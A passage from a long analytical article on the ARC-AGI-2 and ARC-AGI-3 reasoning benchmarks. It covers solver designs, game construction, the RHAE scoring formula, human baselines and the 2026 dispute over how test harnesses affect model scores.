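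Frieder concludes that no single component explains the result. This agrees with ARC Prize's view that accuracy was an engineering problem, but it counts against the other half of the forecast, at least as the contest measured efficiency. Entries had the same processors and 12 hours as in 2025, and the systems that passed 85% did so without an obvious scientific breakthrough. The biggest change was in the quality of the models that teams could download. But the contest limits only the computing done during the test, and the developers of those models had used far more computing beforehand.

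### A solver without a neural network

AlexNot contains no neural network. Case and Danger built it to see how far a program could get without deep learning (*Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, 2026). Like CompressARC, it looks for the best compression of a puzzle's examples, but it does so by searching for programs that a person can read.

AlexNot uses an evolutionary search, altering its better programs and keeping the improvements. It penalises programs for errors and complexity. In the invented task, a program that sends every bar left is simple but wrong about the blue ones, and a program that lists every bar's final position is right but long. The rule about the ends does well on both measures. AlexNot uses hand-written pattern detectors, based on core knowledge, to choose which changes to try first. It also keeps many candidate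 rules, each with an estimated probability, so a person can see the alternatives.

AlexNot scored 13.33% on the public evaluation tasks, using 30 seconds of an ordinary processor's time per task at a cost of $0.000035, over 5,000 times cheaper than NVARC. Case and Danger compare its score with the top three private scores of 2025. This comparison favors AlexNot because a developer can study the public tasks while writing the detectors, as Wind did for his library in 2020.

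Their hidden-task result is more informative. Combined with NVARC's system, AlexNot scored 31.53% on the Kaggle leaderboard, so it probably solved some tasks that the neural system missed. Case and Danger don't propose a return to purely symbolic AI, and the gap between 13% and 91% supports them. Readable rules would still help anyone who wants to know whether a solver has found the intended rule.

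### Whether hidden tasks settle the contamination question

The offline contest rules out several simple explanations for a high score. A system without internet access can't look anything up or pass a puzzle to a person. The private tasks have also never gone through a company's interface, as the semi-private ones have, so their answers are much less likely to be in anyone's training data. According to ARC Prize, teams had to publish their solutions before they received a private score, so they couldn't adjust a program to the private set over thousands of submissions, as might have happened with ARC-AGI-1.

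Chen's 91.25% is therefore very good evidence that a system can solve ARC-AGI-2 tasks it has never seen. It also makes it unlikely that the commercial models' scores come mainly from leaked answers, since a system without access to them did nearly as well.

The contest doesn't remove the separate worry about practice on similar puzzles. The downloadable models were trained on much the same internet data as the commercial ones, including the public ARC tasks, and teams could also train them on generated puzzles. The private tasks also resemble the public ones by design. ARC Prize matched the sets for difficulty so that scores would be comparable, which made the private set closer to a same-source test. Each hidden task has its own rule, but the same designers created it in the same format, drawing on the same stock of ideas.

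In 2026, Faisal reported that a network of 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. The network had no general knowledge from internet text, so its skill must have come from its training puzzles and its design. It still outscored NVARC's system from a year earlier, whose main model was about 50 times larger. Narrow training can evidently produce more than a third of a full score, but it is unclear how much of the rest came from general reasoning and how much from more practice. The most direct way to find out would be to train the same large model with and without ARC-like puzzles and compare the scores. For a leading commercial model, only its developer can do that.

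## Tests in which the rules are learned by acting, and the design of ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, which ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists entirely of games without instructions. The player has to produce examples by acting, so what it can learn depends on what it tries. In a grid puzzle, by contrast, every solver sees the same examples, chosen by the designer.

### Choosing the evidence

In the invented ARC-AGI-1 task with the red and blue objects, the examples couldn't show whether red moves two cells or moves until it touches blue, because the gap was always two cells wide. Suppose the same grid is a game in which the player can move blue and then press a key to make red move. The player can learn which rule is right by moving blue two cells further away before pressing the key, but will learn nothing more by pressing it repeatedly with the gap still at two cells.

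An interactive test can therefore measure whether a player chooses informative actions, which a fixed set of examples can't. A mistaken action can also use up something the player needs later. But a low score is harder to interpret, because the player may never have found the evidence, or may have found it and failed to use it.

### Four earlier tests

DeepMind built the game Alchemy to tell these failures apart. In the version described in *Alchemy* (Wang, King and colleagues, 2021), the player has three stones and twelve potions, and dips the stones in the potions to raise the stones' value. The potions' effects follow one of 167,424 possible "chemistries", which stays the same for ten rounds and then changes. Some regularities hold in every chemistry. For example, red and green potions always have opposite effects, so a player who has seen what red does needn't test green.

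After more than four million practice games, the better of two neural-network agents averaged 156 points. Dipping stones at random until they reach the top value earns 146, and reasoning perfectly from everything seen so far earns 284. The agent's actions revealed the chemistry, but the agent did not use it. In a simplified version without graphics, it scored close to the ideal once the researchers supplied the chemistry. Training it to also count the stones and potions had nearly the same effect, so the failure was not inherent to such networks. *A model-based approach to meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2022) reports significant improvements on the simplified version with an agent that plans ahead.

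*Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) tested an agent called EMPA against 300 people on 90 simple video games. The games showed every object as a plain coloured block, so its appearance gave no clue to what it did. EMPA builds a description of each game's rules, revises it during play and uses it to plan. It explores by bringing together kinds of objects that it hasn't yet seen touch.

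The researchers measured learning efficiency by multiplying the share of levels completed by the number completed per step. Someone who finishes four of five levels in 800 steps gets 0.8 × 4/800, or 0.004. EMPA's efficiency was between a tenth and ten times that of people on 79 of the games, while a standard deep-learning agent was less than a hundredth as efficient as people on 67. However, EMPA describes rules in the language the designers used to write the games, which in Chollet's terms is a very large prior. Tsividis and colleagues leave open whether it would do as well in games that fit its language less closely.

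DeepMind's Adaptive Agent had less built in and trained far more. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes its training in a simulated 3D world where hidden rules determine what happens when objects meet. Bringing a yellow sphere near a black cube, for instance, might make both vanish and a purple cube appear. The training tasks came from a pool of 25 billion. The researchers then fixed the agent's weights and gave it 30 new tasks they had written by hand, with several tries of up to 40 seconds at each.

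The agent's median score rose with the number of tries, about as steeply as the median score of 100 people who had first practised on 23 tasks. But it failed a task that people could solve, which required using one object as a tool to move another. Such situations were extremely rare in its training world. Like Lake and Baroni's network for learning new words, the agent seems to have adapted well mainly to the kinds of problem it had practised.

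In all these games, the score depends on both knowing the rules and playing well. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, tested knowledge of the rules more directly with AutumnBench, a set of 43 small grid worlds. The player first explores a world without a goal or reward. It must then identify what a hidden part of the screen contains, notice when a rule has changed, or make part of the grid match a given pattern.

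People scored 90.2%, compared with 27.5% for o3 and 39.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The human figure is the 80th-percentile result from 20 attempts at each problem, rather than the average, because the researchers thought many of the 517 online participants had made little effort.

People also explored differently from the models, often resetting a world to its starting state and repeating nearly the same actions, which is a good way to isolate the effect of one change. Claude Sonnet 4 never reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. Models also tended to keep a rule they had inferred even when the test contradicted it. Warrier and colleagues didn't test whether more resetting would raise the models' scores, and all the models they tested predate the leading ones of late 2026.

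### The preview games of 2025

In July 2025, ARC Prize published three games as a preview and announced a 30-day contest on three hidden ones. In ls20, one of the public games, the player carries a symbol across a map to a target and must transform the symbol on the way until the two match. In vc33, the player shifts volume between objects until each reaches the right height.

According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview* (2025), the organisers tested eight entries on the hidden games. StochasticGoose, by Dries Smit of Tufa Labs, won with a score of 12.58%. It uses a small neural network to predict which actions will change the screen, and tries those actions more often. In the game vc33, it made nearly 350 clicks that had no effect before it learned which parts of the screen respond. It completed 18 levels in the contest using 255,964 actions.

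Blind Squirrel, by Will Dick, came second with 6.71%. It builds a map of the screens it has seen and the actions that lead from one to another, and it drops actions that change nothing or lead in circles. Whenever it makes progress, it trains a network to estimate how far each earlier screen was from that point, and uses the estimates to choose its next actions.

Both agents' searches were much smarter than random, but they still relied on trying a great many actions until something worked. ARC Prize concluded that some of the preview games had been too easy to solve by random search. The results were also an early sign of how much the scoring would reward efficiency. Fluxonian, an entry that used a language model, completed only five levels, but it took just 11,890 actions and scored 8.04%, higher than Blind Squirrel.

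### What the player sees

The full benchmark has 135 games, which ARC Prize calls environments. The screen is a grid of 64×64 cells in 16 colours. Nothing moves until the player acts, because ARC Prize wanted to test reasoning rather than reflexes. The controls are five keys, an undo command and the selection of a cell. Each game uses only some of these, but games with cell selection offer 4,096 choices on every turn.

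A language model gets a short prompt that begins "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." It is also told which controls are available, but not what they do or what counts as winning. People in the human study received the same information.

An invented game shows how much a player has to work out. The screen has a small red square, a blue ring, a purple patch and a row of yellow cells along the top. The player presses a key and the red square moves, so the player probably controls it. The yellow row also gets one cell shorter, which suggests a limit on moves. Nothing happens when the square enters the ring. After the square crosses the purple patch and turns blue, entering the ring ends the level. The player can't yet tell whether the square has to match the ring's color or just has to visit the patch first.

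The second level has a green ring and two patches, only one of which turns the square green. If matching is the rule, the player has to choose the right patch, and the result shows which idea was correct. The third level adds a patch that changes the square's shape, and the yellow row is too short to try every order. A player who understood the first two levels has only one new thing to learn, while one who got through them by luck still has almost everything to learn.

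The paper *ARC-AGI-3* calls for each game to open with an easy level that shows the player how it works, followed by levels that combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Every game must have several mechanics, so designers can't make a level harder just by enlarging it. Like the grid puzzles, the games assume only core knowledge. They use no letters, digits, recognisable pictures or conventions such as green for "go".

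The 135 games form three sets:

| Set | Games | Use |
|---|---|---|
| Public | 25 | Showing people and developers what the games are like |
| Semi-private | 55 | Testing commercial models through their makers' interfaces |
| Fully private | 55 | Scoring competition entries |

In ARC-AGI-2, public tasks outnumbered private ones by about ten to one. ARC-AGI-3 has more private games than public ones, because ARC Prize believed that companies' models had become good at the grid tests through dense practice on similar puzzles. ARC Prize also made the private games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. They are therefore closer to an out-of-distribution test than the private tasks in ARC-AGI-2, which ARC Prize had matched to the public ones. The official leaderboard excludes scores on the public games. To show how little these scores can mean, ARC Prize released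 a program that gets 100% on the public games by replaying human moves.

### Checks for novelty and luck

The designers wanted each game to differ from existing video games and from the other games in the benchmark. To check whether two games in the benchmark were too similar, they used a test based on program length. If a single program can solve both games and is at least 50% shorter than the combined length of two programs that each solve one, the games are probably too similar.

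The idea comes from the same theory as Chollet's formula, in which shared structure makes a joint description shorter. If two games each need a 400-line program and have nothing in common, a program for both needs about 800 lines. If 300 lines can serve both games, the joint program needs only 500, the shared 300 plus 100 for each game.

That pair would pass as sufficiently different even though the games share three quarters of their solutions, because 500 lines is only 37.5% shorter than 800. If the separate programs are as short as possible, a joint program can hardly ever be 50% shorter than the two combined. It has to solve the game with the longer program, so it can't be shorter than that program, which is at least half the total. Programs that people write are rarely the shortest possible, so the test can still detect near-copies, but passing it is weak evidence that two games need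 different ideas.

The checks against luck are stricter. A program first plays each game at random for up to 50,000 steps, and the game fails if the program completes any level. The program then plays for up to a million steps and must not beat any level after the first. It plays another million steps mainly to find crashes and other bugs.

ARC Prize also maps each level as a network in which every distinct state is a point and every action is an arrow to the next state. It can use this map to calculate, or at least set limits on, the chance that random play will win. The highest acceptable chance is 1 in 10,000. Random play wins the first level of ls20 once in 355 tries, which exceeds this limit, but ARC Prize accepts occasional lucky wins on opening levels.

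These checks show that luck alone is not enough to succeed. They provide less evidence about searches like the ones StochasticGoose and Blind Squirrel used, which learned from the results of their actions. ARC Prize deals with such searches mainly through its scoring, which gives very little credit to a player that needs many more actions than a person.

### What "humans score 100%" means

ARC Prize tested the games on members of the public at a centre in San Francisco, where 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, also from ARC Prize, gives the number of people as 458. Participants were paid $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. Each person had one attempt at a game but could restart the current level. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes.

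About ten people tried each game, and ARC Prize kept a game only if at least two of them completed every level the first time they played it. If fewer did, the designers could revise the game and test it again.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) summarised the outcome as "Humans score 100%. Frontier AI scores 0.26%." As with the earlier ARC tests, the human score means that at least one person finished each game, not that a typical person would finish them all. The AI score also depends on efficiency, so the two are not on the same scale.

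ARC Prize has published the human results for the 25 public games. People finished the game in 145 of 342 attempts, or 42%. All 10 people who tried r11l finished it, compared with 6 of 12 for tr87 and 2 of 14 for bp35. The private games are harder, so people probably finish them less often.

The way ARC Prize filtered the data may also have raised these figures. It counted only attempts of more than 30 actions, which excluded people who gave up almost at once. It also excluded participants who rushed through many games and abandoned the difficult ones, because it thought they had misunderstood how they would be paid.

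The rule that two people must finish each game is fairly lenient. A game that each person has only a 10% chance of finishing would still pass about 26% of the time, so some very hard games could have passed among the 414 candidates. But the rule does show that no game in the set is impossible or needs special training, so an AI system's failure can't be explained by an unsolvable game.

### The scoring formula

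The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). It compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number a person took, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* sets out the current rules:

1. **Level:** divide the human baseline for the level by the agent's number of actions, and square the result. A level that the agent doesn't complete scores zero.
2. **Game:** take a weighted average of the level scores. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on.
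3. **Benchmark:** average the scores of all the games.

Written as a formula, with h for the human baseline, a for the agent's actions and n for the number of levels:

Game score = sum over completed levels of [level number × (h ÷ a)²] ÷ (1 + 2 + … + n)

An agent gets only a little extra credit for playing a level faster than the baseline, and its score for a game can't exceed the combined weight of the levels it has completed.

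Suppose an agent completes the first three levels of a five-level game and gets stuck on the fourth:

| Level | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Efficiency | Squared | Weight | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 20 | 40 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 30 | 120 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 3 | 0.1875 |
| 4 | 40 | not completed | – | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 50 | not completed | – | 0 | 5 | 0 |

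The points add up to 1.6875 and the weights to 15, so the game score is 11.25%. The agent completed only levels 1 to 3, so it could not have scored more than 6/15, or 40%, however fast it had been.

The paper's formula assumes five levels, but its design rules require at least six, and the public games have six to ten. The same performance would score 8.0% in a game with six levels and 3.1% in one with ten.

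ARC Prize's rules are also inconsistent about the extra credit for beating the baseline. In the 20 April 2026 version of the paper, the text caps a level's score at 115%, but the equation caps the efficiency at 1.15 and then squares it, which allows 132%. The current documentation matches the text, allowing "at most 1.15" for a level.

The difference between the text and the equation can change an agent's score. If an agent plays the first four of five levels at 1.15 times human efficiency and the last at 0.7 times, it scores 93% under the text and 100% under the equation. An agent that is slower than the baseline on every level gets the same score under both.

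### How squaring and weighting affect the score

ARC Prize squares the efficiency because it thinks that an agent needing twice as many actions as a person shouldn't get half the credit. It gives later levels more weight because they require more understanding and are harder to pass by luck. Both choices are reasonable, but they have a large combined effect. The agent in the example completed 60% of the levels, and its score could have been any of these:

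| | Efficiency squared | Efficiency not squared |
|---|---|---|
| Later levels count more | 11.25% | 18.3% |
| All levels count equally | 26.25% | 35% |

Squaring also favours uneven performance. An agent that plays every level at half of human efficiency scores 25%. One that matches human efficiency in half the games and completes nothing in the rest scores 50%, although both agents have the same average efficiency.

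For these reasons, a score of 20% doesn't mean that an agent has a fifth of a person's ability or completes a fifth of the levels. RHAE is better suited to ranking agents and to showing whether one has reached the human baseline. Judging what an agent can do at all also requires the number of levels it completed.

### The choice of human baseline

At launch, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, according to The Decoder, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize later replaced the second-best player with the median and raised the cap to 115%. One reason was that, on at least one level, players had to make an early choice without knowing which path was shorter, so a single lucky run could set a standard that good reasoning couldn't reliably match. Together, the two changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

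The median covers only the people who completed the level. If an even number of people finished, ARC Prize uses the slower of the middle two, so with four finishers the baseline is the third-best result. In the public game ft09, eight of the ten players completed level 1, but only four completed levels 4 to 6. The baseline for the last level, which has the most weight, comes from these four most successful players. With so few people, one unusually good or bad result could noticeably change an agent's score.

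An AI system that scores 100% has done considerably better than the average person in the study would under the same scoring rules. In ft09, four people finished all six levels and the other six completed between none and three. Even if everyone had played fast enough to get the maximum score for the levels they completed, the ten players would have averaged 46%. For the five public games that exactly ten people tried, the same calculation gives an average of at most 67%.

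momom2, a forum commenter, called the contrast between 100% for people and less than 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that ARC Prize had adjusted its measure to get the result it wanted. The criticism is fair as far as the slogan is concerned, since the human figure reflects the selection of games and not an average score. momom2 also described the score as close to a yes-or-no test of matching the best human. That goes too far, because the current baseline is a median, and an agent at half of human efficiency still gets a quarter of the credit.

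### The limit on actions

Testing a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars, so ARC Prize stops an agent once it has taken five times as many actions on a level as the human baseline. According to the paper, this hardly affects scores, because an agent that needed more actions than that would get less than 4% for the level anyway.

This argument covers the level on which the agent stops, but not the levels after it. Suppose an agent plays level 1 of a five-level game at human efficiency, needs six times the baseline to understand level 2, and would then play the last three levels as well as a person. Without the limit, it would score 87%, but if its run ends on level 2, it scores 6.7%. An agent could plausibly start slowly and then understand the game fully, so the limit could greatly lower some agents' scores. Only longer runs can show how often this happens.

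The limit makes very low scores easier to interpret. An agent that completes a level within the limit gets at least 4% for that level, so one that completed every level would score at least 4% overall. Inefficiency alone therefore can't explain the 0.26% score at launch, and the models must have left most of the benchmark unfinished.

### What the action count leaves out

RHAE doesn't count reasoning, failed internal attempts or tool use, as long as nothing changes in the game. A model can therefore use an hour and a large sum of money on one move without losing points. The paper presents the number of actions as a single proxy for data, time, computing and risk. It is a good proxy for data and risk, because each action reveals something and may do harm, but a poor one for computing. ARC Prize reports the cost of each run separately.

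Unlike Chollet's formula, RHAE measures only the experience an agent gains within the game and leaves out what it knew before it started. An agent that had practised on thousands of similar games would still get full credit for playing efficiently. ARC Prize tries to prevent this through the design of the hidden games and by limiting its official leaderboard to general-purpose models that nobody has specially prepared for the test. It can check the software around a model, but not what the company trained the model on.

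## ARC-AGI-3 scores and the dispute over the test setup, 2026

When ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best of four leading models scored 0.5%. In November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with one harness and 70.3% with another. ARC Prize, OpenAI and outside researchers have disagreed since the summer about which kind of score to use.

The table gives the main results. The Standard harness is ARC Prize's common setup for all models, while the Provider Adapter uses each company's own method of continuing a long conversation.

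| 2026 | Model | Setup | Games | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | Semi-private | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Semi-private | 7.8% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | Public | 13.3% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | Semi-private | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own | Public | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 62.7% |
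| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Standard | Semi-private | 49.8% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Standard | Semi-private | 81.2% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | Semi-private | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Standard | Semi-private | 70.3% |
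| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | Provider Adapter | Semi-private | 100% |

ARC Prize lists one score per model on its results page and doesn't name the setup. For GPT-6, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6.2, that score matches the Provider Adapter result, so Fable 5.2's 97.7% probably comes from the adapter too. The Standard scores for October and November come from Faisal's account of the results ARC Prize announced in December.

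### How models failed in the spring

GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which followed the launch models, scored 0.43% and 0.18% on the semi-private games. ARC Prize staff reviewed 160 replays of the two models and their written reasoning for *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. The staff wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had AI coding agents compare it with the model's reasoning, and checked the findings by hand.

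The most common error was to identify what an action did without working out what it was for. In the game cd82, the player has to turn a container and pour paint from it to copy a target picture. Opus had identified the key that turned the container by its fourth move and the key that poured the paint by its sixth. It never combined the two actions, and its score was zero.

The models also mistook the games for others from their training data. GPT-5.5 mistook ls20, the symbol-carrying game from the 2025 preview, for Breakout, an arcade game where the player knocks out bricks with a ball. It then used its actions to test things that only made sense in Breakout.

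In other cases, a model won a level with a wrong theory of the game. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 actions on the theory that a click teleported its character, and the level happened to be solvable that way. The second level required pushing objects and matching shapes, but Opus kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them.

GPT-5.5 had trouble committing to a theory. On ar25, where movements are mirrored, Opus recognised the mirror after four moves. GPT-5.5 described it too, but went on to consider Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi without settling on anything. Opus typically had the opposite problem and committed to a theory too early.

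GPT-5.5 didn't return its reasoning in the ordinary test, so ARC Prize analysed separate runs with a setup that made the model explain itself more. This makes the analysis weaker evidence about the errors in GPT-5.5's scored runs than about those in Opus's. ARC Prize also didn't consider whether the harness had caused some of the errors.

### What each harness keeps between moves

The Standard harness sends the model a text history of earlier screens and the model's visible replies, but not the hidden reasoning that came before each reply. When the history exceeds 175,000 characters, the harness drops the oldest turns. Even at one character per cell, this limit allows only about 42 screens, and a game can last several hundred moves.

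In the invented game from the previous section, the red square has to turn blue before it enters the blue ring. Suppose a model works out in its hidden reasoning that the colours have to match, but replies only with its next key press. On the following move, it can see which key it pressed but not its reasoning, so it has to work out the colour rule again. Under the instructions, the model can include in its reply anything it will need later. If it writes "square must match ring", the note remains available only until the harness drops that turn, so the model has to keep repeating it.

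The Provider Adapter returns the hidden reasoning to the model on the next move, in a form that ARC Prize can't read. When the history gets too long, the model writes a summary to replace the old turns, a step developers call compaction. In the same game, the model would still have its idea about colours on the next move, and could later include it in the summary.

### OpenAI's two settings

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% in early July, and Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% two weeks later. On 29 July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) argued that the test setup caused much of its model's poor result. OpenAI replayed the 25 public games through its own interface, with hidden reasoning kept and compaction turned on. Sol's score on these games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it used a sixth as many output tokens because it no longer had to reinterpret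 the game on every move.

OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester would score 48% on the same games. By that estimate, Sol was still below the average tester, but much closer than its official score suggested.

Sol scored 38.3% on the public games, while Opus 5 scored 30.2% on the harder semi-private games, so these scores don't show that Sol was better. In the Standard harness, Sol's semi-private score was 59% of its public score. At the same ratio, Sol would score about 22% on the semi-private games with the new settings, below Opus. This is a rough estimate, because the settings might help more or less on harder games. Opus might also have gained from similar settings.

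OpenAI's result also suggests another explanation for some of the errors in ARC Prize's analysis of the spring replays. GPT-5.5 kept reconsidering what kind of game it was playing, which could easily happen to a model that loses its reasoning after every move. Opus's errors are harder to explain this way, because it held on to its wrong theories across many moves.

### Harnesses built for the test

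ARC Prize had expected arguments about harnesses, and *ARC-AGI-3* explains why the official leaderboard excludes specially prepared systems. A developer who writes strategies for these games into a harness supplies some of the intelligence, as Wind did with his library in 2020.

To see how much a harness could affect scores, ARC Prize hired researchers to build general harnesses using only three public games, then tested the harnesses on the rest of the public set. On a variant of the game tr87, a harness from Duke University raised Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1%. On bp35, the model scored 0% with or without it. ARC Prize concluded that the model could read the screens, and that success with engineered harnesses doesn't carry over to unseen games.

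The first conclusion follows from the tr87 result, but the second is too strong. The researchers had worked with three other games, so the harness carried over to one unseen game, tr87, and failed on another, bp35. The results show that a harness's benefits can be huge but very uneven.

The most specialised harnesses produced high scores on the public games well before official scores reached similar levels. Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, reported 95.35% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 13.3% in the Standard harness and 38.3% with OpenAI's settings. Their harness, Schema, has the model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against the record of play, and plan with the program. If a game scored below 80, they reran it at a higher reasoning effort and kept the better result, which raises the total somewhat.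 ARC Prize had not verified the score.

*PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is simpler and less tied to the benchmark. It starts with an ordinary coding agent, which can read and write files and run programs. Its harness records every action and resulting screen in a log. The agent can search the log with code, for example to find each moment when the score changed, so nobody has to decide in advance which details will matter.

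With the log, GPT-5.5 averaged 41.2% on the public games, compared with 24.0% for the same coding agent without it. An agent that could only read the log scored 23.1%. Adding text search raised the score to 27.2%, and letting the agent run Python programs raised it to 38.3%. In m0r0, a game about moving two blocks through a maze, the agent with the log wrote a program to simulate the game's rules and used it to search for routes of more than 50 moves. It scored 100% in all five runs, while the agent without a log averaged 34.2%.

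Results varied a lot between runs. When Fox and colleagues counted only GPT-5.5's best of five attempts at each game, its score rose from 41.2% to 60.1%. A score from a single run of an expensive test can therefore differ noticeably from the model's average. When allowed more actions, Claude Fable 5 averaged 94.6% in PRO-LONG.

After OpenAI published its July results, François Chollet clarified which test setups he considered acceptable. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, he ruled out harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general settings that were "not developed for ARC-AGI-3" and that every customer could use. This would exclude Schema and allow OpenAI's two settings. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but considered this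 acceptable if ARC Prize reports the settings and costs.

PRO-LONG is harder to classify because the idea of a searchable log is evidently not specific to ARC-AGI-3, although its developers did test it there. Fox and colleagues also used it on the dungeon game NetHack, where it raised GPT-5.6's average best score over five attempts from 13.5% to 24.5%. ARC Prize treats PRO-LONG scores as results for a model and its tools together, and doesn't treat them as equivalent to scores from its two official setups.

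### GPT-6 Astra

In September, ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on the semi-private games in both harnesses, at six levels of reasoning effort:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost (rounded) | Adapter cost (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
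| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

Reasoning effort made a large difference in the Standard harness but almost none in the adapter. More effort also often made a run cheaper, presumably because the model wasted fewer moves and each move requires resending the history.

The last row is puzzling because Astra scored twice as high in the Standard harness with no reasoning effort as with low effort. This may be because a model without hidden reasoning works through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. If "none" means no hidden reasoning, the adapter had none to preserve at this setting, so its advantage of more than 60 points must have come from compaction or some other difference between the setups.

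Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, objected that many reports, including one from her own outlet, The Next Web, had compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness. She also pointed out that Astra scored 34 points higher in the adapter with no reasoning effort than in the Standard harness with maximum effort.

She is right to object to the comparison, but the headline is overstated. On the Standard harness alone, OpenAI's best score rose from 7.8% with Sol to 62.7% with Astra. With retained reasoning and compaction, Sol scored only 38.3%, even on the easier public games. The 99.9% score required both the new model and the new setup.

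In the adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person or better. It had expected people to remain more efficient even after machines could finish the games.

Astra cost far more than a person. Its best run cost about $342 for each of the 55 games, while ARC Prize paid people about $12.78 per game attempted, plus bonuses. ARC Prize also estimated that a human brain uses 0.067 cents' worth of electricity per game, and called this a closer comparison with AI. But Astra's price covers chips, buildings and profit as well as electricity, so it would be fairer to compare the brain's electricity with Astra's, which ARC Prize doesn't report.

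### Astra's notes and tools

While playing, Astra wrote notes in a shorthand that it made up for each game. In s5i5, where the player changes the length of coloured mechanisms, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", meaning an ordered series of changes to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. In wa30 it wrote "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", meaning that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west. Other models had done something similar, but ARC Prize found Astra's notes unusually precise and compact.

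The notes are good evidence that Astra had worked out which parts of the screen mattered in a game. They are easier to interpret than a final score, because a reader can check whether a recorded rule is true. But they don't show everything the model used to choose a move, since much of its reasoning stayed hidden.

When ARC Prize ran Astra in PRO-LONG, the model wrote programs as well as notes. For tu93, a maze with guards, it first wrote a program to find routes, then added one for combat and one to predict the guards' patrols. It used a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened. The people who set the human baseline had no code interpreter or notepad, so ARC Prize considers these runs a different kind of test.

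### Separating the adapter's parts

The Provider Adapter changes several things at once. Lencevicius (2026), in *When the harness decides success*, tried to separate them by running Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash on four public games in four setups:

| Old turns | Invitation to take notes | Hidden reasoning kept | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Yes | No | 9.2% |
| Summarised | Yes | No | 63.1% |
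| Summarised | No | No | 36.3% |
| Summarised | No | Yes | 71.8% |

The first row is close to the Standard harness and the last is the Provider Adapter. Summaries combined with notes closed 86% of the gap between the two without hidden reasoning. If that holds for other models, ARC Prize could remove most of the Standard harness's disadvantage by letting every model summarise its history in the same way, rather than relying on reasoning that only the provider can read.

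The evidence for this is thin. Lencevicius counted one run per game in each setup, and he chose games where the adapter was already known to help a lot. Two runs of the same game in the same Standard-like setup scored 58% and 18%. He also replaced one run in the third setup after changing the size limit for summaries. Counting the original run would raise that average from 36.3% to 49.7% and reduce the share of the gap attributed to hidden reasoning from 57% to 35%. The large benefit from summaries in the second row doesn't depend on that choice.

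ARC Prize's published runs of the same model, Gemini, on all 25 public games fit the idea that forgetting does more harm later in a game. In the Standard harness, Gemini completed 39 of the 47 early levels it reached (levels 1 and 2), but only 15 of 26 from level 4 onwards. In the adapter, it completed 47 of 50 early levels and 63 of 75 from level 4 onwards. Lencevicius warns that these figures largely restate where each run stopped, because a run ends at the first level the model can't finish.

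### Strong on grids and weak on games

Some models that do well on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 score close to zero on the games of ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 in November and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. A version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.81%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5 had a similar ARC-AGI-2 score, 83.9%, but scored 72.44% on ARC-AGI-3.

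These differences suggest that being able to find a rule in given examples isn't enough to do well in the games, which also require exploring, choosing a goal and remembering what happened. The differences also fit ARC Prize's suspicion that practice on similar puzzles has inflated scores on the grid tests.

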